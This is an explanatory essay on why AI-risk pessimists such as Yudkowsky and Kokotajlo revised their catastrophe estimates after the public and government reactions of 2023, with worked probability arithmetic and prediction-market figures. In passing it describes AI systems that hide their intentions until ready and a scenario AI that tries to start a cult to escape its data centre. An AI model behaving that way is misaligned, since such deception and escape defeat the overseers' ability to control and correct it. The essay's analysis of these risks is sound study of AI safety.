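# Government action, public reaction and human enhancement as reasons AI pessimists gave for lowering their estimates of catastrophe

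## What a catastrophe estimate is and how a non-technical condition can change it

A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who work on AI safety usually call it p(doom). The term began as shorthand on web forums around 2009 and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about AI. Estimates vary widely. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next hundred years. In 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put his estimate below 0.01%.

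The pessimists are researchers whose estimates range from about even odds to near certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He told a reporter that the chance of AI killing the reporter was 99.5%, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile from September 2025. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gave 70 to 80% in April 2025. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50% in October 2026, assuming somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental work.

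Catastrophe estimates do not all measure the same thing. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later led research at the US government's AI Safety Institute, gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. AI takeover accounted for 22 of those percentage points. The rest covered other ways that people could die or the future could go wrong, such as a permanent dystopia that people build for themselves. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, noted that some people mean death within five or ten years and others within a century or two, and that some assume superintelligence exists while others do not. Without that assumption, someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone can still give a much lower overall estimate, because they expect governments to prevent anyone from building it.

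Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, or what is good for people. Soares expects it to fail. He argued on Razib Khan's podcast that developers "grow" AI systems instead of engineering them, and that even slightly wrong goals could lead these systems to wipe out humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add in *AI Survival Stories* that the goals of powerful AIs would tend to conflict with human goals, since resources are scarce and humans plan to keep the AIs under control. A reviewer in Lawfare called the thesis of the book Soares co-wrote unproven, and thought it depended on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

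Much could happen in that time besides technical progress on alignment. Soares likes to stress the "if" in the book's title. Pessimists have named an enforced halt, meaning a binding international ban on building more capable AI, with monitoring and penalties, and human intelligence augmentation, meaning making people markedly more intelligent by genetic, neurological or other means. Some have also pointed to the public and governments responding better than expected, as Yudkowsky did in 2023 when the public reaction surprised him.

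### Three meanings of a reason for less worry

When a pessimist gives a reason for being less worried, it can be any of three things, and readers easily mix them up.

A pessimist may only be giving a conditional estimate, which is the figure they would give if a named event happened. Someone who says "I would be much less worried if the great powers banned this" has not changed their mind yet, and may think a ban has one chance in a thousand. Yudkowsky wants more statements of this kind. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he complained that people trade the bare number like an astrological sign, and that two people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world. He said the useful figure is "action-conditional doom" and suggested asking people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. One reply pointed out that every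 policy leaves some risk, so it is unclear whether a remaining chance of 50%, 10% or 1% counts as prevention. That seems right, and asking for the conditional estimate as a number would address it. *In partial defence of p(doom)* partly defends the bare figure. It recommends giving an honest number to people who have never heard the arguments and asking them for theirs, since the answer shows how familiar they are with the topic and lets the questioner follow up with "why?".

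The pessimist may instead lower the overall estimate because the condition has come about or become more likely. This requires an event that was at least partly unexpected, for reasons explained below.

The third possibility is that a person moves their effort to a plan that now looks less hopeless than the old one, while their estimate stays the same or even rises. MIRI turned to policy work while its leaders remained deeply pessimistic. Cappelen and colleagues explain that such a move can make sense because each route to survival calls for different work. Someone who expects survival to come through a ban should prepare to turn an AI accident into support for one, whereas someone who hopes for alignment should fund alignment research. The choice depends on how likely each route is and how far effort can change that likelihood. A new interest in treaties is therefore poor evidence that someone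 has become more hopeful.

### The arithmetic of a halt

Take the enforced halt as the example. Let h be the chance that an effective one arrives in time. Let d1 be the conditional estimate with a halt and d0 the conditional estimate without one. The overall estimate P is then the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

P = h·d1 + (1 − h)·d0

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in h gives P = d0 − h·(d0 − d1). If the two conditional estimates stay fixed, a rise in h lowers P by the size of the rise times the gap (d0 − d1). If a halt would make no difference to the danger, the gap is zero, and good political news that raises h leaves P unchanged.

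As an invented example, suppose a pessimist puts the probability of doom at 0.98 without a halt (d0) and 0.50 with one (d1). Political conditions then improve, and the probability of a halt (h) rises from 1% to 5%.

- At h = 1%, P = 0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.5%.
- At h = 5%, P = 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 95.6%.

A fivefold increase in the chance of a halt lowers the estimate of catastrophe by less than two points, from 97.5% to 95.6%, but it nearly doubles the chance of survival, from 2.5% to 4.4%. The change looks small when only the catastrophe estimates are compared.

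Suppose instead that somebody starts near even odds, with d0 = 0.5 and d1 = 0.1, and raises h from 10% to 30%. P falls from 46% to 38%. The chance of survival rises only from 54% to 62%, although a drop of eight points looks like a much bigger change of mind.

Which of the two moved further depends on the scale. Many people in this field think in log-odds, which means they divide the chance of an outcome by the chance of its opposite and count the doublings between one ratio and another. For the near-certain pessimist, the odds of survival go up by a factor of 1.81, or 0.86 of a doubling. For the person near even odds, the factor is 1.39, or 0.48 of a doubling. The near-certain pessimist therefore moved further on this scale, even though the change looks smaller in percentage points. Yudkowsky has said that his essay *Death with Dignity* was about fighting for changes in log-odds and never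 tried to give an absolute number. That scale is sensible for someone in his position, because almost nothing short of a rescue would noticeably change his estimate in percentage points.

The formula also covers public alarm and augmentation. Public alarm mainly affects h, but it could also lower d0 if worried governments regulate AI companies more carefully without halting them. Augmentation mostly affects d1. If nobody knows how to end a halt safely, d1 might stay at 0.5, but if people become able enough to solve alignment during the halt, it might fall to 0.1. This matters only if a halt happens, so the drop in d1 lowers P by 0.4 of a percentage point when h is 1% and by two points when h is 5%. A crash augmentation programme without a halt would have to work through d0.

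Bad technical news can raise P while also making an increase in h more useful. Suppose d0 rises from 0.96 to 0.98 because alignment research is going poorly, while h stays at 1% and d1 at 0.5. P then rises from 95.5% to 97.5%. The gap between d0 and d1 also widens from 0.46 to 0.48, so each additional percentage point of h lowers P by 0.48 points instead of 0.46. A person who takes up policy work in response has a good reason to change plans, even though they have become more pessimistic.

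Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of doom from four routes to survival. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough, humanity might ban the research, the AIs' goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Doom requires all four routes to fail, so they multiply the chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier routes have failed. One of their sample characters has the most hope for a ban, giving it a 30% chance, with 5% for scientific barriers, 20% for alignment and 10% for oversight. The chance of doom is then 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 47.9%.

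In the terms used above, this character has h = 0.30, d0 = 0.684 and d1 = 0. d1 is zero by definition, because Cappelen and colleagues count a ban as a success only if it protects humanity for thousands of years. By that standard, 30% is generous. Someone who counts an imperfect ten-year treaty as a halt should give a higher h and a much higher d1. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give different values of h, so it helps to ask for both h and d1.

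### What a pessimist should already have expected

So far h has gone up. Whether it should go up after an encouraging event depends on what the person expected beforehand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about this in 2023, thinking mainly of people who were not very worried but became more worried each time a new model came out.

His example has the same two branches as the formula. In it, you are 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart", and you would put doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Your estimate today should then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is 42%. If you say 10% today while expecting to be frightened later, your estimate leaves out that expectation.

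Good news works the same way. Suppose the near-certain pessimist's h would be 5% after a strong public reaction to AI and 1% without one. If they had thought a strong reaction 90% likely, their h was 4.6% beforehand, and P falls by about 0.2 percentage points when the reaction comes. If they had thought it only 10% likely, their h was 1.4%, and P falls by about 1.7 points. The public's reaction is the same in both cases, and P falls further in the second almost entirely because the pessimist had been more wrong about the public.

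A reasonable person can sometimes predict which way their own estimate will move, because only the expected change has to be zero. Carlsmith calls it a misconception to think otherwise. Somebody who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. That likely small increase is balanced by a 1% chance that their estimate will fall to zero.

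The near-certain pessimist with h at 1% is in this position. There will probably be no halt, in which case P rises from 97.5% to 98%, but a halt would lower it to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are equal. A pessimist who grows slightly gloomier each year without a treaty may therefore be reasoning well.

However, a person should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Carlsmith uses this limit mostly against people who put the risk near zero, but he notes that it applies equally to people at 99.99%, so they have to be about 99% sure that their estimate will never fall to 99%. The limit allows more change at 97.5%. Someone with that estimate gives survival a 2.5% chance, and can allow up to one chance in four that they will someday raise it to 10%. Carlsmith also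 recalls someone who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, and he is right that evidence doesn't work like that. If some public reactions would have been bad news, others have to be good news.

A pessimist's lowered estimate can be hard to interpret because the earlier number was often not carefully considered. Carlsmith, for example, had published a 5% estimate for doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then, which implied only about an 8% risk if such AI did arrive. When he imagined actually facing it, he found he would be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He advises people in this position to say "oops" and move straight to the better number, without delaying for the sake of consistency. A lowered estimate may reflect a surprise, or the person may never have thought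 much about how the public would react. Carlsmith did think that the world's sympathy for worries about AI had surprised some pessimists slightly in the direction of optimism.

### Yudkowsky's list of ways out

Yudkowsky himself opened a market on the possible reasons for a good outcome, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. It is on Manifold, a website where people bet play money called mana on future events. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work. An option's price serves as the traders' probability that it will be the reason if the outcome is okay. The prices don't measure how likely an okay outcome is. "Okay" is a high standard that requires people now alive to escape death and other awful fates, and the future to get at least a fifth of the value it could possibly have had.

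Three of his options are non-technical at the start:

- Option A is that humanity "successfully coordinates worldwide to prevent the creation of powerful AGIs" until it has augmentation, uploading or some other way past its present fragility. Uploading means scanning a human brain and running it as a computer simulation.
- Option B is that humanity "puts forth a tremendous effort, and delays AI for long enough", and works so hard on alignment in the meantime that it solves the problem first.
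- Option N is a crash project to augment human intelligence with neurotechnology or neurofeedback training. It produces people who can solve alignment in time, "despite Earth civ not slowing AI down much", as a duplicate of the market on Manifold words it.

In early 2023, traders put option A at about 5%, B at 6% and N at 1.3%. The table tracks A and B into early 2026, along with option E, in which an unaligned AI's goals happen to include a happy universe with existing humans in it.

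| Date | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Manifold, about June 2025 | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Manifold, mid-2025 | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Manifold, about November 2025 | 1.1% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Manifold, about December 2025 | 1.3% | 6% | 33% |
| Manifold, early 2026 | 3% | 6% | 1.3% |

N had dropped out of the visible list by 2025, when the cheapest options on view cost 1%.

The table includes option E as a warning that very small trades can move these prices a lot. Nothing happened in the world around December 2025 to make a lucky accident twenty times likelier and then unlikely again. One trader on Manifold noticed that three mana would lift an answer from 0% to 10%, in a market with a pool of roughly 150,000. Another trader with strong beliefs pushed a different option to 80%. In a sister market on Manifold, where users add their own answers, the second-placed answer, at 14%,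 was "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz". Krantz is a trader.

The question is only about worlds where things went well, so people's complaint that you can't collect your winnings if you are dead is weaker than it sounds. A worse problem is that the bet may not pay for many years, so it can make sense to guess what other traders will do next and ignore the question. The options also overlap, since a good outcome could easily result partly from A and partly from B. Yudkowsky warns on the page that splitting "okay" into fifteen stories makes people give it more total probability than they otherwise would.

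The fall in A from 5% to 3% is therefore far too small to mean anything. The rough ranking has held across the snapshots. Traders give most of the probability to the technical problem being easier than Yudkowsky thinks, or to AI progress being naturally slow enough to learn from mistakes, while A and B together have stayed between about 7% and 12%.

We could not read the probability of a halt directly from even a steady price. If we treat A and B as the halt route, which is only roughly right, and "okay" as plain survival, their combined 9% from early 2026 is the share of good outcomes that involve a halt. For the near-certain pessimist, with d0 = 0.98 and d1 = 0.50, that share corresponds to an h of about 0.4%. With d0 = 0.5 and d1 = 0.1, it corresponds to an h of about 5%, because many more good outcomes then happen without a halt. If the near-certain pessimist put h at 5%, a halt would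 account for 57% of the futures in which humanity survives.

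## The public reaction that surprised Yudkowsky in 2023

In March 2023 Yudkowsky said that ordinary people seemed more willing to stop building AI than he had assumed. He had been writing about his expectations for years.

### What he expected before 2023

In 2017 Yudkowsky published an essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted 10% of the time.

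Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking panicky, so they try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm lets them all leave without looking foolish, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. It has this effect even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky could not remember a single alarm in his life that had gone off for a real fire.

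Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would never have an alarm like that. There would be warning signs, such as the program AlphaGo's victory over a champion at the board game Go, but somebody could always argue that the latest feat had merely been easier than people thought. Leading scientists would keep calling AGI distant until they could personally see how to build it. If a general panic broke out, it would be a coincidence, set off by something like a Hollywood film and focused on fairly trivial dangers.

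He also proposed a "law of continued failure". Suppose a country protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords stored as plain text, and thieves then reveal a hundred million of them. The country won't suddenly become careful, because a country able to learn that lesson would not have used such passwords in the first place. By the same reasoning, institutions that dismissed the danger of AI in 2017 would still say silly things about it when the signs grew stronger.

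By 2021 Yudkowsky was gloomier. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the new research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from anonymous invitees in a text chat, published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone.

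One participant asked whether the difficulty was mainly technical or social. Yudkowsky answered that it was technical, and that everybody would still die even if the social situation were vastly better. He said a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later, and neither could a handful of major governments "who aren't willing to start nuclear wars over things." A participant objected that this sounded like a very large coordination problem. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but that Earth was never going to do that. He said the problem was technical relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination.

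The participant had a point. Yudkowsky's answer depends on a political forecast that governments would never be determined enough to stop everyone, even though the answer sounds like a judgement about engineering. If that forecast was wrong, the difficulty was partly social.

Another question was whether to try to make the public fear this research, so that every such project became hard to run. Yudkowsky asked what the delay would achieve if everybody still died at the end. He worried that frightened people would also block a project that had finally found a way to align AI, and that officials might use the fear to argue for a government project, so that the right side would get AGI first. A participant answered that a lack of public support had probably slowed the genetic manipulation of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky thought this example supported his view, because the public's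 hostility had driven the science into other countries and left no room for good uses of it. He did not dismiss the strategy entirely, but he said that nobody had described how it would end in victory.

He thought that h, the chance of an effective halt in the formula above, was tiny. He also thought that the delays public fear might realistically cause would leave the danger roughly unchanged, so the gap between d0 and d1 was also small for those delays.

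On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published *Death with Dignity*. The title and one of the answers in it were jokes, but the rest was serious. A critic responded with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* ("outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand). The critic summarised Yudkowsky as saying that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible strategy, and that the way to improve the log-odds of survival is to think of oneself as dying with dignity. The critic found this framing depressing and doubted that it would help. Yudkowsky kept the idea and returned to it when explaining why he spoke out in 2023.

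*AGI Ruin*, his long list of reasons to expect disaster, followed in June 2022. One reason is that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker ones. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only postpone the disaster, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. They were also unlikely to all hold back, since the leaders of some large groups, such as Facebook AI Research, openly scorned talk of safety.

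He concluded that whoever first had a powerful AI would need to use it for some act about as drastic as destroying all the world's GPUs. He expected every such act he knew of to stay outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people take seriously in public discussion.

In all this, Yudkowsky said a lot about researchers, companies and governments but very little about how ordinary people would react to hearing about AGI. He always accepted that it could frighten the public, but he doubted that the fear would do any good, and he seems to have assumed that few people would support simply not building it.

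### From February to March 2023

About three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. He was as pessimistic about politics as before. The heads of major AI labs seemed to him openly contemptuous of the danger, and he thought politicians did not understand it. He said they would find it more natural to worry that terrorists might get AI first than to accept that everybody would die no matter who got it first. When one of the hosts asked why countries couldn't all agree to be careful, he asked how the world could get to a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of GPUs. He said that any hope would come from a technical solution, and that people who hoped for a political one had not understood the technical problem.

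Yudkowsky had been disappointed before when powerful people paid attention to AI risk. In 2015, Elon Musk came to a conference about the risk of an AI disaster, and Yudkowsky thought humanity might now start to act as if it cared. By his account, the conference led to OpenAI, which he considered close to the worst possible response. He decided then that humanity would not rise to the occasion.

Yudkowsky did notice one improvement, which was that AI had become powerful enough for him to say in public what he had thought for years without people finding it incomprehensible. He described his appearance on the show as an experiment, and the response was mixed. The hosts had planned to discuss cryptocurrency next but no longer saw the point, and one said the conversation had left him shaken. Some listeners called it doomerism and compared it to earlier fears of nuclear war.

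At the end of March an open letter called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He said so in TIME on the day the letter came out, and called instead for an indefinite worldwide ban that governments would enforce by airstrike if necessary.

In two short paragraphs of the article, Yudkowsky wrote that some friends had told him how people outside the AI industry react when they first hear that AGI might cause extinction. They say "maybe we should not build AGI, then." This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was simpler and saner than what he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously, but he did not say that the outlook had improved. He wrote that people who talk so sensibly deserve to hear how bad the situation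 is, and that nobody should tell them a six-month pause will fix it.

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* reached a wider audience than Yudkowsky's earlier writing. A copy was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can. One reader there reported that the article had come up at a White House press briefing, and compared a clip of the briefing to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore an approaching comet. Another said things were going at least a bit better than Yudkowsky had thought a month earlier. A third was alarmed that such a prominent figure wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers.

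The day after the article appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded a long interview with Yudkowsky. Patel began by asking what the point had been, given that governments were unlikely to adopt such a treaty. Yudkowsky said he had thought so too, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry were open to the idea. "I assumed that this concept had no popular support," he said. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." To him, it seemed foolish and undignified not even to try saying what ought to be done.

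Patel asked Yudkowsky whether anyone in government had contacted him and seemed to have the broad outline right. Yudkowsky said no, and that he was relying on reports about normal people. Those reports surprised Patel, who would have expected Silicon Valley's eccentrics to accept such a strange message first. Yudkowsky, hesitating over the word, wondered whether it was "a midwit thing". "Midwit" is slang for someone just clever enough to talk themselves out of something obvious.

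Patel also worried that calling for a halt too early would use up the public's willingness to stop. Yudkowsky agreed that the systems of 2023 were not dangerous, so Patel thought it might be better to wait for a model like GPT-6. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't trust himself or anyone else to time a political campaign so cleverly. He didn't know what GPT-5 would be able to do, and even if it was harmless, businesses might by then depend on AI so heavily that stopping would be harder. He also argued that algorithms would keep improving under any limit on computing power, so a halt that began with more capable systems would leave less time before AI became dangerous.

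Events have partly supported Patel, since much stronger models than GPT-4 came out and humanity survived. But Yudkowsky had himself said that the world would more likely than not survive GPT-5. His argument was about how hard it would be to stop later, and the world's survival in the meantime doesn't show that he was wrong about that.

In a short TED talk that April, he repeated that he expected everyone to die and that he had heard people outside the tech industry were getting the point faster than people inside it.

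### What changed in his view

Yudkowsky changed his mind about what was worth saying and trying. In February he told the Bankless hosts that only a technical solution offered any hope. By the end of March he was publicly asking for a political one, and he told Patel that this made sense because he had heard people outside California were more open to it.

Yudkowsky came closest to reporting a change of mind when Patel asked about errors in his model of AI. He said that most of the news of the past twenty years had been bad. The most favourable development, in his view, was that AI had taken a strange side path on which the systems visibly alarm people before it is too late, so that "maybe we get more sensible global policy". He probably would not have said this in February, when he believed that political hopes rested on a misunderstanding.

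Yudkowsky's view of what a halt would take had changed much less. In 2021 he had written off major governments, mentioning in passing an exception for any that were willing to start nuclear wars over AI. Eighteen months later, in TIME, he called for governments to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a large training run.

He still told Patel, "I think we are all going to die," just before explaining why it was worth speaking up anyway. In a note of 31 March he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. He added that if a lot of people woke up one day and decided that they didn't want to die, a coalition of nuclear powers could carry out the proposal even if Russia refused to join, a scenario he called extraordinary rather than impossible.

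Yudkowsky announced no lower catastrophe estimate in the article or in either interview, and the figure in the New York Times profile of September 2025 was still 99.5%. This is weak evidence that his estimate did not change. He told Patel that he avoids putting probabilities on when AI will arrive because doing so makes him stupider, and a change would hardly show in an estimate so close to certainty. When Patel suggested that learning the problem was half as hard might take him from 99% to 98%, he said "Sure" and moved on. He may have become slightly more hopeful in 2023 without putting a number on it.

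Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, was more explicit a year later. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about the political side.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

If the public was more sensible than Yudkowsky had assumed, governments might conceivably handle AI as they have handled nuclear weapons. Patel asked him why cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union had worked. Yudkowsky answered that neither side wanted a nuclear war and both understood what would lead to one. Everyone had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Diplomats and soldiers also knew how a conflict could escalate, so they could recognise and avoid early moves that would end in a full nuclear exchange.

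Patel replied that no government wants a misaligned AI either, and that there were already warning signs. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had behaved strangely enough to reach the front page of the New York Times. He asked why a worse accident with GPT-5 shouldn't become the Hiroshima of AI, well before some later model killed everyone.

Yudkowsky let Patel guess the first part of his reply, that a dangerous AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. His more general point was that people would not understand how the accident was connected to the catastrophe. He compared AI to nuclear weapons that spit out gold. Larger ones spit out more gold, until one is large enough to ignite the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate how large that is. After each success, prestigious scientists say that everything is fine. Manhattan Project physicists also worried that a bomb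 might ignite the atmosphere, as he had mentioned on Bankless, but they were able to do a solid calculation.

He had also told the Bankless hosts why he expected AI accidents to have little effect as warnings. Covid killed a million Americans, and as far as he could tell the health agencies had learned almost nothing from it. He found it hard to imagine an AI accident that killed a hundred thousand people. If driverless cars crashed into one another and killed that many, he thought, it would not look like the fault of AGI, since nobody would have put an AGI in charge of cars. He expected superintelligence to kill everyone before weaker systems had killed a million people.

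Patel replied with the good point that nuclear reactors also produce something like gold, in the form of cheap energy, and the world still tried to stop Iran from using enriched uranium for anything else. Yudkowsky answered that everybody knows which nuclear systems yield a little gold and which are weapons, and that even the weapons can't destroy the world without a series of human decisions. The first difference is real, because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and a bomb needs much more enrichment than a power station. In 2023 nobody could say how many GPUs were too many. Yudkowsky's "tiny shred of hope" this time was that people might treat any giant pile of GPUs as dangerous without knowing the exact threshold.

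The reaction his friends described did not depend on understanding any of this. People who had probably never heard of a training run said not to build AGI as soon as they heard what it might do, without needing to see a city destroyed first. The nuclear comparison is therefore a weak argument against the public ever wanting a halt. It better supports the claim that governments would struggle to agree on exactly what to forbid, and to keep forbidding something that made money every year and had not yet killed anyone.

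### How much the reports could show

Yudkowsky treated what he had heard as hearsay, telling Patel about "reports" and "rumors" and saying that people were "allegedly, and we will see" able to appreciate how fast AI was moving. He did not say how many people his friends had talked to or how they had put the question. His friends were probably worried about AI themselves, and people are often polite when a friend explains how everybody might die. The reports are more credible because several friends told him the same thing and because it contradicted what he had believed.

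Someone who says over dinner that maybe we shouldn't build AGI also hasn't committed to anything. They might never think about it again, or have second thoughts on learning that a ban could mean slower medical research or an airstrike on another country's data centre. Opinion polls are much better than a few conversations at showing how many people hold the view, but they too have trouble measuring what people would give up for it.

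For twenty years Yudkowsky had been arguing with people who had chosen to work on AI and mostly wanted to continue, so anyone who judged public opinion by them would expect too little of the public. Outsiders might have given the same sensible answer in 2017 if somebody had asked them, in which case he had learned that his sample was unrepresentative, and society had not become any wiser. ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably also changed some minds by making the power of AI visible, but second-hand reports from a single month can't separate the two explanations. If better AI makes people more alarmed, their alarm may keep growing as AI improves, but if they disliked the idea all along, their dislike had done little to slow AI down by 2023.

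Yudkowsky's own fire alarm essay provides a less hopeful explanation for the difference between outsiders and the industry. A person who hears about extinction from a friend is much like the student alone in the smoky room, since no colleagues are watching and nobody nearby is pretending to be calm. The AI researchers were more like the student sitting with two actors who pretended to be calm. If this is why outsiders answered so sensibly, some of them would answer differently as officials or members of a parliament, with famous scientists assuring everyone that there was no danger. The reports also did not bear on his 2021 worry that governments would turn public fear into a reason to build AGI first. Testing that would have required evidence about officials, and he had not yet heard from one who seemed to understand the problem.

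## How far the reaction should have lowered estimates

Yudkowsky never quantified his surprise of 2023, but other people lowered their estimates that year and explained why. Some critics thought the pessimists should have lowered theirs much further.

### Estimates that fell in 2023

Daniel Kokotajlo, then working at OpenAI, said in 2023 that he put the probability of doom at 70%. A reader remembered him saying 85% shortly before and asked why the chance of survival had doubled. Kokotajlo did not dispute the earlier figure. He replied that Hinton and Bengio had publicly expressed worry, and that the big labs kept saying superintelligence might come soon, might kill everyone and needed regulation. He said the public and elites had also responded better than he expected to the open letter and Yudkowsky's podcast tour, although he thought both were incompetently done. He also gave a technical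 reason, some progress in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

Kokotajlo had worried that the companies would unite, call the worriers fanatics, and keep governments convinced until it was too late. That now looked less likely, but the bad future he thought most likely was still possible. In that future, a government regulates AI, but the rules don't gain significant time, because companies weaken them or because everyone remembers the race with China when the time comes to slow down.

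In the same discussion, he gave about a 20% chance that people would coordinate to avoid building the dangerous kinds of AI for several years, long enough to find a way out of the danger. This was roughly two thirds of his remaining hope, and most of the rest was the chance that a simple goal such as honesty would work as a target for alignment. If politics explained the whole fall in his catastrophe estimate from 85% to 70%, his chance of successful coordination must have risen from about 5% to about 20%, which is a big change of mind about governments. But he also said that his catastrophe estimate was much less stable than his views on when AI would arrive, so we should not rely heavily on this arithmetic.

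Another participant agreed that events were going better than their median prediction but had become more pessimistic anyway. Most of their hope had rested on two especially good futures, one in which AI stalled before reaching human level and one in which humanity handled the risk with unusual competence. They expected that by 2023 competent labs would be making serious efforts to avoid a race and governments would have received finished proposals for regulation. Neither had happened. Kokotajlo replied that he had given up on both good futures by 2021.

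The same news can move two reasonable people's estimates in opposite directions. Suppose, as an invented example, that doom is 99% likely if society ignores the danger, 90% likely if it makes a middling effort, and 20% likely if it responds superbly. One person gives these responses chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, so their estimate is 78.7%. Another gives them 30%, 68% and 2%, for an estimate of 91.3%. If it then becomes clear that the effort will be middling, both should say 90%, so the first person's estimate rises by about eleven points and the second's falls by about one. A public reaction that beats expectations therefore may not lower a person's estimate, depending on how likely they had thought an even better response was.

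Smaller changes came from people who had been less pessimistic. At the end of 2023, when a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how people's views had changed that year, one respondent reported lowering their estimate from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously. They called this a double surprise, because GPT-4 had not surprised them much but had clearly surprised the governments. The respondent was about to join the British government's new AI safety institute and expected its main benefit to be a mature field of policy and testing, in place before anyone needed it.

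Another respondent lowered their estimate because proposals that had been unthinkable were now open for discussion. They called the change moderate, since AI also seemed to be arriving sooner. They had also stopped worrying that people in AI safety were "cranks", because Hinton and Bengio were on the same side. This reason differs from the others because support from famous scientists may raise the estimate by making the danger look more real, as well as lower it by making a good response more likely.

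### The charge that pessimists updated too little

Soon after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made the general case against the pessimists in four steps.

1. Many stories of AI catastrophe assumed that society would miss the danger or do little about it. The essay calls this the assumption of an inattentive humanity.
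2. By late 2023 that assumption had failed. There had been the executive order, a British summit on AI safety, a hearing in Congress, an open letter and a statement about extinction from leading scientists, all while AI was fairly harmless and had hardly touched the economy.
3. Attention will grow as AI becomes more powerful. People think ahead and often listen to experts, the capabilities will increase visibly over years, and not being killed by AI is a natural thing to care about.
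4. Substantial regulation will therefore probably come without any special push, so people worried about AI should spend their effort on making it good.

There is good evidence that people made the assumption. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote a scenario in which somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and another AI tries to start a cult that will free it from its data centre. In the story, the public forgets these events as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected at the time that people understand oil spills and would be far more frightened by a new technology that was getting stronger every year. He had been calling this kind of mistake "sleepwalk bias" since 2016.

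Yudkowsky had made a similar forecast in 2013. He expected that as AI improved, the rest of society would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and Deep Blue's win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He thought the same people would keep saying the same things about robot overlords and lost jobs.

The size of the surprise is harder to measure. After the executive order, one observer suggested that five years earlier he would have put the chance of a federal response at least that good, relative to AI progress, at about 1%. David Manheim, who works on AI policy, said the same was true of him. Schubert replied that people who think this must have had seriously wrong models and should rethink things more widely.

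One critic went further. Before ChatGPT, he had told Yudkowsky and others that they were too gloomy about governance, and he now thought they should revise their views more in response to the mistake. He took it as a sign that they relied too much on their own detailed models of how things work, and were too confident in a fast takeoff (a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within weeks or less) and in catastrophe itself.

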